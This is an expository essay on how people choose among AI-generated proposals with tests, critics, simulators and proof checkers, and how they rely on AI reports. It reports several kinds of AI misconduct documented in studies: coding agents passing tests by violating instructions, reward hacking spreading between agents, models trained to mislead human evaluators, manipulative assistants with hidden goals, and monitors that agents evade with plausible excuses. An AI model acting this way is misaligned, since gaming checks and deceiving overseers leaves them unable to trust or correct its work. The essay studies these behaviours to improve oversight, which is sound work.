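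In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often coding agents pass tests by violating their instructions. They altered the tests to contradict the written instructions, so that every pass was a violation. They told the agents to follow the instructions, and to stop and report any faulty test. On problems from SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks where one expected answer was wrong and 54% of those where two tests contradicted each other. On shorter, self-contained problems with one wrong expected answer, it passed only 2.9%.

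These rates show what an agent does when honest work cannot pass, so they would be lower in ordinary use. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) instead examined 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 cybersecurity challenges that could be solved. Without any instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved the task legitimately only 26.1% of the time. About 37% of passes involved cheating, so only 63% of the proposals that passed were good.

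METR found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on difficult tasks that take eight hours or more, according to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), a summary of METR's report.

Current models differ enormously. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests, and Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models on 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the spread:

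| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The small differences mean little because the margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5). Gray Swan's definition also covers more than passing a test dishonestly. It includes, for example, an agent that had to free up storage space and deleted a file another team was still using. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance, and a selector may change *f* more by switching generators than by improving the tests.

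Cheating can also spread from one agent to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that shared a record of each other's work. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. The share rose to 94% after agents saw a teammate's cheat that had been accepted. Most agents copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected.

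The formulas assume that attempts are independent. When agents share a record, this assumption fails, and one false pass can turn into dozens. A selector who wants many proposals should generate them separately, or at least keep rejected work out of the agents' view.

### Hiding checks, tightening them and stopping early

The most direct remedy is to hide the check from the generator. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the agents, cheating fell to almost zero, but the agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks, since visible tests help an honest agent find its mistakes. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored legitimate performance and prevented some of the cheating. A selector can also show the agent some of the tests and hide the rest.

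A hidden check loses value with use. If the selector tells the generator which hidden tests failed, the generator can tailor its next proposals to those tests. Even without this feedback, some bad proposals will pass by luck if the selector runs the check on enough of them. If 100 bad proposals each have a 5% chance of passing, about five will pass. It therefore makes sense to save one check for the end and run it only on the chosen proposal, where it can reveal a flaw that the earlier checks missed.

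Instructions help less reliably. With a stricter prompt, GPT-5's cheating on one set of impossible tasks fell from 92% to 1%, but o3 still cheated on 33%. In Kouremetis's experiment, warnings reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% overall, but four models cheated more. An AI monitor that reads the agent's work can catch some of the remaining cheating. Zhong and colleagues' monitors detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench problems, where some agents gave plausible excuses for cheating.

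Effort spent lowering *f* usually helps more than effort spent generating more proposals. More than half of the passing proposals are good only if *f* is below *p*/(1 − *p*), which is roughly *p* when good proposals are rare. On the task where 1% of proposals are good, reducing *f* from 10% to 1% raises the share of good passes from 9% to 50%, and reducing it to 0.1% raises the share to 91%. Increasing *n* cannot raise this share. *T1* (2025) proves that, in a simplified case where half of all answers are right, a checker that is better at rejecting wrong answers makes best-of-*n* more accurate for any *n* of two or more.

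Combining tools can lower *f*. Two checks that each pass 10% of bad proposals would together pass 1% if their mistakes were independent. Running the same critic twice won't achieve this, because repeated verdicts on the same proposal are not independent, as *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* notes. Different tools can do better. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026) cites 2025 work in which a combination of weak checkers closed part of the gap between what a generator can produce and what a selector can pick out.

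Stopping early is the easiest remedy. In the example with 100 tasks, 96% of the tasks that still have no passing proposal after two attempts are hard. At that point, a selector may do better to use a stronger generator or do the task themselves than to request a third attempt. Agents can also stop early. When Zhong and colleagues let agents hand an impossible task back to a person, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with only a small loss on solvable tasks. This option made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1. Requiring agents to keep trying, with repeated submissions and feedback, raised the average pass rate on solvable tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised the cheating rate on impossible tasks from 33% to 38%.

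When a checker gives a graded score, it is hard to know when to stop generating proposals, because the top score keeps rising after quality has peaked. The person choosing needs some evidence from outside the checker. For instance, they could take a few past tasks, pick the top-scoring proposal from batches of 10, 100 and 1,000, and have an expert rate these without knowing which batch each came from. They could then use the smallest batch size after which the ratings stop improving.

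## How people decide with a tool's report in front of them

The calculations about choosing from many proposals assume that the selector accepts what passes a check and rejects what fails. In practice, a person often reads the report and then decides for themselves. They can dismiss a correct warning, or reject a good proposal because of a mistaken one.

### What people approve without help

People often approve wrong answers, and training an AI system on human approval can make this worse. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed this with two small language models. One answered questions about long texts and argued for its answers, and thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer. The other wrote short programs, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests.

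The researchers then trained the models to score well on stand-ins for human approval. For the questions, these were reward models built from people's ratings. For the programs, the reward was passing the two simplest tests available, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check a program with two or three simple tests. The table gives the share of wrong answers that people approved:

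| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of answers and arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training barely improved the models' performance on the tasks. Evaluators spent slightly longer on each program after the training, so they weren't trying less hard. But wrong programs now often passed every test an evaluator wrote and were harder to read. The question-answering model learned to support wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments.

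These models are far weaker than current ones, and the time limits were short, so the percentages may not apply today, though the mechanism still could. Training on approval removes the flaws that people notice, so the remaining flaws are more likely to be hidden attributes. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the models misled people far less.

### Heeding, ignoring and believing a report

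Suppose a critic reviews the account page that can leak one customer's data to another. If it points out the leak, the developer can heed this true warning and fix the page, or ignore it. A developer who rewrites sound code because of a mistaken comment has believed a false alarm. One who stops looking because the critic found nothing has taken a clean report as a guarantee.

*Over-reliance* means following a tool when it is wrong, as the last two developers do, and *under-reliance* means disregarding it when it is right. People also make mistakes without a tool, so *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) counts over-reliance only where people do worse with a mistaken tool than they would have done alone.

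Njeri, a Kenyan clinician, acted on a correct warning from an AI tool that checks her notes. She credits the tool with helping her recognize a child's condition, which a specialist then confirmed. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," she told Michigan Public (2026).

A catch like this doesn't show that patients do better overall. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial of the same tool, AI Consult, with 9,691 patients and 103 clinicians, 52 of whom had the tool. According to ReachMD, the tool improved clinicians' decisions and notes, but treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Treatment failed for only about 200 patients, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

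People can also fail to use good advice. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without a language model. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians may have underused the model's answers or asked it less useful questions than the researchers did.

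### When a report helps on balance

Whether a tool improves decisions depends on how often it is right when the person is wrong, how often the reverse happens, and what the person does in each case. The change in accuracy is roughly

$$aW - (1-s)L$$

Here *W* is the share of cases where the person would be wrong and the tool is right, and the person adopts the tool's answer in a fraction *a* of those cases. *L* is the share of cases where the person would be right and the tool is wrong, and the person keeps their own answer in a fraction *s* of those.

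Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured all four. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions about skin conditions. After each answer, they saw the answer and sources of an AI system called CORA, and could change their own. CORA was right in 23.2% of cases where the physician had been wrong, counted as a share of all decisions, and physicians adopted its answer 64.3% of the time. It was wrong in 6.5% of cases where the physician had been right, and they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time. The formula gives

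$$0.643 \times 23.2 - 0.354 \times 6.5 \approx 12.6 \text{ points}$$

The actual gain was 11.8 points, from 70.8% to 82.6%, because physicians also abandoned six right answers that CORA had agreed with. With a worse tool, for which *W* was 10% and *L* was 25%, the same habits would lower their accuracy by 2.4 points.

Over-reliance on a tool has few chances to do harm when the tool is very accurate. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial with pathologists in which the AI prediction was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations. Accuracy fell after AI help in 32 observations, or 0.6% of the total.

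However, even experts can follow a tool when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On mammograms with a wrong suggestion, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

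People who have been taught about AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician reports a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They could consult ChatGPT on six invented cases, and about 70% did. Those whose ChatGPT suggestions contained planted errors had significantly lower diagnostic scores.

### Reviewers who look where the tool looked

A report also affects which parts of a proposal a person examines. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers carried out 72 reviews of small programs with planted problems. They worked alone in a third of the reviews and started from a review by ChatGPT in another third. In the rest, they started from a review that listed every planted problem and that the researchers presented as AI-written.

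Developers who worked alone found a median of 50% of the planted problems. Those who started from ChatGPT's review also found a median of 50%, even though the review already contained 42% of the problems on average. They would have found about 71% if they had searched for the remaining problems as successfully as the developers working alone, so the review mostly replaced their own search instead of adding to it.

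Developers working alone also commented on more lines of code, 484 different lines in total compared with 371 for those who started from ChatGPT's review. The second group reported more problems overall, but the extra ones were minor.

Developers given the complete review reported nearly all the planted problems, but they didn't save time. They took an average of 57 minutes with the complete review, 56 with ChatGPT's review and 42 with neither, though these differences could be due to chance. Developers still had to read each comment and check it against the code.

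In the experiment, ChatGPT used a 2023 model that missed more than half of the planted problems. Current critics do much better, but a better critic doesn't necessarily make people search harder for what it missed. ChatGPT's review of one program, a Python stopwatch, reported no issues, although the program had four planted ones. A developer who looks mainly at flagged lines would have no particular place to start on a program like that.

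### Evidence, verdicts and reasoning

A report can give a verdict, the reasoning behind it, the evidence for it, or all three. Jain and colleagues compared these in a fact-checking task. An AI system searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned from them and judged whether a sentence written by another AI was accurate. The researchers focused on 280 sentences where the system was unsure. The system judged about 60% of these correctly, a lower rate than people working alone.

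The experiment had ten conditions, with about 72 participants in each. Participants without help were right 69.3% of the time. The only kind of report that significantly improved accuracy, to 73.3%, showed the search results and selected quotations without any reasoning or verdict.

Separating the sentences by whether the AI system was right shows why. With the quotations, people did better on the sentences it got right (79.3% compared with 71.3%) and no worse on those it got wrong (64.0% compared with 61.5%). Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% when the system was right, but significantly lowered it when the system was wrong. A verdict with a confidence score also caused over-reliance. Two opposing arguments neither helped nor hurt, and participants may have ignored them.

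In Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, however, reasoning helped. The researchers randomly assigned 101 radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each, either alone or with one of three kinds of report from GPT-4:

| Report | Change in accuracy (points) | How often radiologists gave the AI's diagnosis when it was wrong |
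|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis alone | +5.0 (could be chance) | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood | +2.5 (could be chance) | 63% to 80% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the AI's explanation was right. These figures come from only four to seven wrong diagnoses per format, but a list of alternatives did not keep the radiologists from following its first entry.

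Step-by-step reasoning may have helped partly because the diagnoses that came with it were more accurate. GPT-4 was right on 80% of the cases when it gave its reasoning step by step and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the diagnoses were equally accurate in every format, the reasoning made no significant difference. A separate analysis that adjusted for the AI's errors still favoured the reasoning.

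The two studies also tested different readers. The radiologists, who averaged 13.6 years' experience, could compare each step with the image. Jain and colleagues' participants had no special training in fact-checking, and the AI system's reasoning was often wrong on the sentences they saw. But in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, biased AI answers misled even physicians, and showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect.

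Evidence can mislead too. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians whether CORA's sources supported its answers. When physicians who had been right saw a wrong answer from CORA, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where they found no support for CORA's, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought a source supported it. The physicians themselves judged whether there was support, so some may have rated a source as supportive because they already found the answer persuasive. The sources were still informative overall, since CORA was right on 92.9% of questions where most physicians saw support and 65.8% of the others.

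### Letting the person or the AI decide each case

An organization can collect answers from the AI and from people separately, without showing people the AI's answer, and use a rule to choose between them. Researchers call this *routing*. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's judgment when its confidence was above 62% and otherwise used a majority vote of people. This rule was right on 89.3% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 80.6% for people alone. When the people also saw the AI's search results and quotations, accuracy rose to 91.3%.

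Routing helped less in later studies. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, on questions about subjects such as long texts, science and deception. Routing gave the right answer 69.3% of the time, barely more than the 68.9% for GPT-5-mini alone. People were right and the AI was wrong on 8.9% of the questions, but the AI's confidence was little help in identifying them.

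*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) reports the largest study of this kind, with 416 people and 3,957 questions. The questions included whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was being deceptive. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. On 12.7% of the questions, the groups were right and Sonnet was wrong, so a perfect rule for choosing between them would have been right 78.0% of the time.

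No rule came close to that overall. Across 260 combinations of questions, confidence measures and sources, even the best rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. One reason is that the AI's confidence was only a moderate guide to whether its answers were right. When one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet were picked at random, the right one had the higher stated confidence 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

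Shi and colleagues also tested two kinds of help. One showed people three possible answers from Sonnet, with a short reason for each. The other used Google's Gemini to split a question into parts, fill in those it was confident about and leave the rest to the person.

| | No help | Three possible answers | Question in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy where the helping AI was wrong | 36% to 37% | 20.6% | 21.8% |
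| Correct judgments of unsafe plans | 89.7% | 81.2% | 84.9% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of the questions. Without help, people corrected 36.7% of those errors, or the 12.7% of all questions mentioned above. When shown three possible answers, they corrected 20.6%, or about 7% of all questions. Even a perfect routing rule would then have produced the right answer only about 72% of the time.

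The results also varied greatly by task. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness. On a set of factual questions, the three possible answers, which Sonnet wrote without web search, lowered accuracy by 26.3 points. On the deception questions, Sonnet's first choice was sometimes wrong when another answer on the list was correct. In those cases, only 11% of the people who chose a listed answer picked the correct one, though nobody had told them which answer Sonnet ranked first.

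The researchers did not treat these comparisons as proof that the help caused the changes, because the groups of raters may have differed in other ways. But Xu and colleagues saw a similar pattern. On questions where the AI was unsure, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI's answer was right, but only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and that smaller gain could be due to chance.

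The average can therefore hide the result that matters to a selector. If their job is to catch what the AI missed, help that brings their judgments closer to the AI's can make them worse at it.

### A private warning about a persuasive AI

An AI system that helps someone choose may also be trying to steer them. In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), 120 people each made four decisions after a conversation with an AI system: whom to hire, which files to share, which business strategy to present and which fund to invest in. In two of the four, the system had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to hire the weaker candidate.

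In half of the study, a second AI model, called a *warden*, read the conversation and could send the person private advice. The warden was the weaker of the two models, and it could not block messages or see the first system's reasoning. The manipulative system succeeded 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The warden clearly helped in three of the four situations, but its effect in the fourth, hiring, could have been due to chance.

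The warden also raised false alarms. It sometimes flagged an ordinary discussion of two candidates' strengths as manipulation, or honest advice to aim for the highest expected return as suspicious. When the AI system was honest, people with a warden made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often on average than people without one. Some of these mistakes were less serious than they look in that figure, because people who refused an honest request for access to a folder often offered to share the specific files instead.

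Whether the warden is worth having depends on how common manipulation is. If it prevents 35 bad decisions per 100 manipulative conversations and spoils 8.6 good ones per 100 honest conversations, it breaks even when about 20% of conversations are manipulative. If a manipulated decision does ten times as much damage as a spoiled one, the break-even point falls to about 2.4%. These figures assume that the averages from four artificial situations hold elsewhere.

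### Choosing what goes in the report

The fact-checking experiment is the best support for showing people evidence they can check without giving them a verdict, but the benefit did not last. By a later round, participants' unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped, and the version with reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores made people less accurate. A team that introduces a report should therefore measure its effect again after people have had some practice.

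Asking people for a judgment before showing them the report could plausibly help, because they have to search without knowing which lines it flags. Tufano and colleagues recommend this for code review but did not test it. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which making people decide first reduced over-reliance. The evidence from medicine is less clear. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial in which AI advice improved diagnoses whether physicians saw it before or after forming an opinion. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians always answered first but still abandoned about a third of their right answers when CORA's answer was wrong.

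Examining a proposal before reading the tool's report is less convenient. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at a Swedish company tried an AI review that appeared at the start and an assistant they could question when they wanted. They generally preferred the review at the start, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. A company could show the AI review first for routine changes and require an independent look first for changes that could do serious damage.

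There is less direct evidence for limiting the number of comments. A study of 4,335 pull requests, cited by Yang and colleagues, found that developers acted on many AI comments but complained about irrelevant ones, and that pull requests took longer to close on average. Tufano and colleagues' complete reviews had about half as many comments as ChatGPT's but took just as long to work through. Fewer comments may still help people notice the serious ones. AI Consult marks its alerts green, yellow or red to limit the mental load on clinicians. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), clinicians who used it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, but that result reflects the whole tool, not just the colours.

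A report can also state what the tool did not examine. General warnings seem too weak. Jain and colleagues told participants in several places that the AI's evidence could be misleading and that claims might be missing, yet people still over-relied on its verdicts. A specific statement might work better because it gives the reader something to do. A developer working on the account page would know where to look after reading "I did not test what happens when a customer cancels a request", but not after reading "No problems found". None of the experiments above tested a statement like that.

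Without a tool's report, a person responsible for approving a proposal may be unable to tell what still needs checking. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to do so.

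## Whether the tools remove the problem or move it

A developer who cannot tell whether an account page leaks data can ask a critic to check it, but a clean report does not show that the critic would have noticed a leak. Tests, simulators and formal statements can also have hidden flaws, so using them may only replace one thing the developer cannot judge with another. A second tool could check the first, but someone would then have to judge the second tool.

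*Pramana* (2026) argues that this regress is unavoidable when one AI model judges another's work. Measuring the judge's accuracy requires known correct answers. Test suites supply some, but they miss bugs. To get better answers, someone must either solve the problem the judge was there to solve or find a stronger judge and then measure its accuracy too.

### Objections from 1979 and 1984

The objection is older than AI critics. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that a written proof is only one step towards trusting a theorem. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem after colleagues have read the proof, retold it in their own words, generalized it and used it elsewhere. Even then they can be wrong, as they were about Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture, which was accepted for eleven years before Heawood found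 a fatal flaw.

They argued that proofs about programs get no such treatment because they are so long and dull that nobody will read them. They imagined a programmer who gives a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". The programmer could believe the message only on blind faith, and still wouldn't know the limits within which the program works.

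De Millo and colleagues wrongly thought that such a verifier would never exist. Computers now check proofs hundreds of times longer than the one they imagined. There is also less reason for their demand that people read the proof, because a small kernel can check every step.

However, two of their arguments don't depend on the state of technology. One is that people's requirements for a program start out informal, while a specification is formal, so somebody has to translate them informally, and no proof covers that step. The other is that a proof that a program matches its specification is valuable only if people arrived at the two independently. When a program fails, programmers often change the program to suit the specification or the specification to suit the program. An AI system that writes both can make the same changes in a single session.

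The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied in a *Letter to the Editor* that the paper made excellent observations but drew the wrong conclusions about verification. He thought it compared a reasonable engineering approach that ignores verification with an unrealistic kind of verification that only naive supporters wanted, though he conceded there were quite a few of them. Forty years later, Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*, reported that the paper would appear in a collection of classics and that a colleague of the collection's editor had accused it of polemical overreach.

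Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, showed that reading a program may not be enough either. His example in Thompson (1984), *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, was a compiler, the program that turns the source code people write into the machine code that computers run. The attack has three steps:

1. Change the compiler so that whenever it compiles the login program, it adds code that accepts a password known to the attacker.
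2. Change it again so that whenever it compiles a new copy of itself, it adds both changes to the copy.
3. Compile this version once, then delete both changes from the source code.

In Thompson's example, every new copy of the compiler adds a secret password to the login program, even though the source code of both programs looks clean. Thompson concluded that no amount of source code scrutiny protects people from untrusted code. A proof checker is also a compiled program, so someone who has read every line of its kernel still has to trust the compiler and the hardware.

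Diverse double-compiling, which uses a second, unrelated compiler, is a partial defence. A reader points to it in a note on an annotated copy of Thompson's lecture, citing their own PhD dissertation. An investigator uses the second compiler to compile the suspect compiler's clean source code, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. If nobody has tampered with the suspect compiler and its builds are repeatable, the final version matches it exactly. The investigator still has to trust that the second compiler doesn't contain the same hidden code, but that is a much weaker assumption than trusting it to have no flaws.

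### A plan that fools the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) applies the objection to a person who uses an AI simulator to choose plans. In its thought experiment, a camera films a diamond in a vault full of devices that can stop thieves in ways too complicated for the owner to follow. An AI model predicts what the camera will show, given the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions. The owner approves plans whose predicted video ends with the diamond in place, and the AI system searches for plans that would get this approval.

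Suppose one plan locks the thief out, and another lets the thief take the diamond and leave a perfect fake. The simulator correctly predicts that the camera would show what looks like a diamond in both cases. The owner can't tell the plans apart by watching the predicted videos, and more accurate predictions would not help.

More cameras would rule out plans that fool only one of them. But if all the cameras share one recorder, a plan that tampers with the recorder fools them all, however many there are. Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install many independent sensors, but they don't want to rely on this, because a capable enough system might find plans that fool every sensor. They also consider it dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it.

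Christiano and colleagues propose asking the model instead. To predict the images correctly after a theft, the model must somehow take the theft into account. They call such information *latent knowledge* because the model uses it without reporting it. Engineers could train an extra part of the model, a *reporter*, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They would train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

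This training could produce two kinds of reporter. A *direct translator* puts the model's conclusions into human terms. A *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan keeps the thief out | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
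| The thief openly takes the diamond | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| The thief leaves a perfect fake | Apparent diamond | No | Yes |

People can correctly label the situations in the top two rows, and both reporters give the same answers there. The reporters differ only in the bottom row, where the owner needs help. If people mislabel some training examples, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces their mistakes. The reporter's honesty has become a hidden attribute, and tests on situations that people understand cannot reveal it.

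One reply is to avoid AI systems that choose plans nobody understands. Christiano and colleagues worry that someone will build such systems anyway if they work well. Another reply is that training may produce the honest reporter naturally, because the model has already worked out what happened and only has to put it into words. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible, but they want a method that works even in the worst case, and they describe how several training methods could fail.

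The thought experiment shows that such failures are possible, but it doesn't show how common they would be. It also applies most strongly when nobody can check the outcome independently. An owner who can have a jeweller examine the stone afterwards may lose one diamond but will learn not to trust the simulated videos.

### When judging the tool is easier than judging the proposal

A shopkeeper can't feel the difference between a 980-gram bag of flour and a 1,000-gram one. A scale solves that problem, but the shopkeeper then has to know whether the scale is accurate. They can check this in seconds with a known weight, then use the scale for thousands of bags. Replacing a hard judgment with an easier one can therefore be a large gain.

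How much easier it is depends on how much the selector must inspect, whether one inspection serves many proposals, whether they can confirm a report cheaply, and whether the tool's errors are independent of the generator's. The four kinds of tool differ on all of these:

| Tool | What to inspect | Does one inspection serve many proposals? | How to confirm a report | Are its errors independent of the generator's? |
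|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The kernel, the formal statement and its definitions | The kernel serves all proofs, the statement only proofs of that statement | Run other kernels on the proof | Mostly, unless the generator exploits a bug or also writes the statement |
| Tests | Inputs and expected answers | Yes, for all proposals for the same task | Rerun the test | Only if the tests don't repeat the generator's reading of the task |
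| Simulator | How well past predictions matched reality | Yes, for similar conditions and outcomes | Often only by carrying out the plan | More likely if it rests on measured physical laws than on a similar AI model |
| Critic | Its record on known flaws | Partly, but each comment needs its own judgment | Easy if the comment shows how to reproduce the flaw | Often not |

Of these tools, proof checkers most reduce how much a person has to read. Even for the classification of finite simple groups, the definitions that matter are only about 2% of the imported library, though a reader still needs the expertise to understand them.

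A selector can check one set of expected test answers and use it on a hundred proposals, but only if someone can say what the answers should be. The researchers couldn't do that for many of the patches that PatchDiff flagged. A simulator can also be used on many proposals once someone has compared it with reality, but only for the outcomes they compared. ManiGuard's simulator was a good guide to robots' success but not to their safety violations.

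Nobody can read a critic's neural network the way they can read a test, so selectors rely on the critic's track record and its comments. Many comments are easy to confirm. Shen and colleagues found that 216 of the 232 reviews that rejected a code change included a reproduction, either an input with its output or a command with its result. A developer can rerun the reproduction instead of trusting the critic.

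When a critic approves a change, readers have nothing they can rerun to confirm the verdict. The critic may also approve a change even after finding a defect in it. At high effort, Anthropic's small Haiku model accepted 28 wrong changes, though it had named the defect in 16 of those reviews. By contrast, anyone with a large enough computer can confirm an accepted proof by checking it again.

### What a second tool adds

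If a selector can't judge a tool directly, a second one may catch what it misses. Consider again the 720 proposals, 90 of them flawed, that passed a tool with 70% recall and false alarms on 10% of sound proposals. The selector now runs another tool with the same error rates on them:

| Second tool | Flawed proposals that pass both | Sound proposals that pass both | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|
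| Independent errors | 27 | 567 | 4.5% |
| Catches a third of the flaws that the first missed | 60 | 567 | 9.6% |
| Identical errors | 90 | 630 | 12.5% |

The independent tool catches 63 of the remaining 90 flawed proposals, but it also rejects another 63 sound ones. The tool with identical errors changes nothing, and its agreement may give the selector false confidence. All three tools are equally accurate on their own, so the selector can't tell from their accuracy which one would help.

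The same reasoning applies to a generator and the tool that checks it. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses a formula from earlier work on software reliability. Let *b* be the chance that the generator makes a flaw on a given task, and *t* the chance that the tool misses it. The average chance that a flaw gets through is

$$P_{\text{escape}} = \mathbb{E}[b]\,\mathbb{E}[t] + \mathrm{Cov}(b, t)$$

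𝔼 means the average over all tasks, and the covariance measures how far *b* and *t* rise and fall together. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard. On easy tasks, the generator produces a flawed proposal 10% of the time and the tool misses 10% of flaws. On hard tasks, both figures are 50%. Each averages 30%, so if they were independent, 9% of proposals would have an undetected flaw. The actual figure is 1% on easy tasks and 25% on hard ones, or 13% overall. This happens even if the generator and the tool have nothing in common except that both do worse on the same tasks.

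Shared training can make a tool more likely to miss the generator's flaws. Ghanem proposes measuring this by dividing the tool's miss rate on the generator's flaws by its miss rate on flaws from elsewhere. If a critic misses 30% of bugs that people planted but 60% of the generator's bugs, the ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 means the tool's errors are independent of the generator's.

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed that people make correlated errors. They had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-defence program, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than if their failures had been independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. After an initial screening, it ran the 48 remaining programs on a million random cases. At least two programs failed together on 429 cases, compared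 with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

Many of these failures came from the same mistake in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Several versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. The mistake appeared in versions written by different companies' agents and in different programming languages.

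Combining programs still helped. When Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from every group of three, the average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups. Much of this gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times, while the other 47 averaged about 173 failures each. The share that never failed also rose, from 56% of single programs to 68% of groups.

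### How often AI models make the same mistakes

Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, versus the 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

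Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that mistakes become more similar as models improve. They showed that AI judges rate models like themselves too highly. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67% correct, although the Llama model was 10 percentage points more accurate. All nine judges favoured similar models even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

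Recent models also share many errors. *FinGREAT* (2026) tested 44 models on 483 passages from financial documents. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra made 35 errors each, 27 of them on the same passages. If their errors had been independent, they would have overlapped on about three passages. Even a perfect rule for choosing between the two models' answers could therefore have corrected only 8 of either model's 35 errors. Some of the overlap may come from ambiguous passages, not from anything the models have in common.

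Shared errors make a panel of AI judges less informative than its size suggests. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *φ*, they provide about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi}$$

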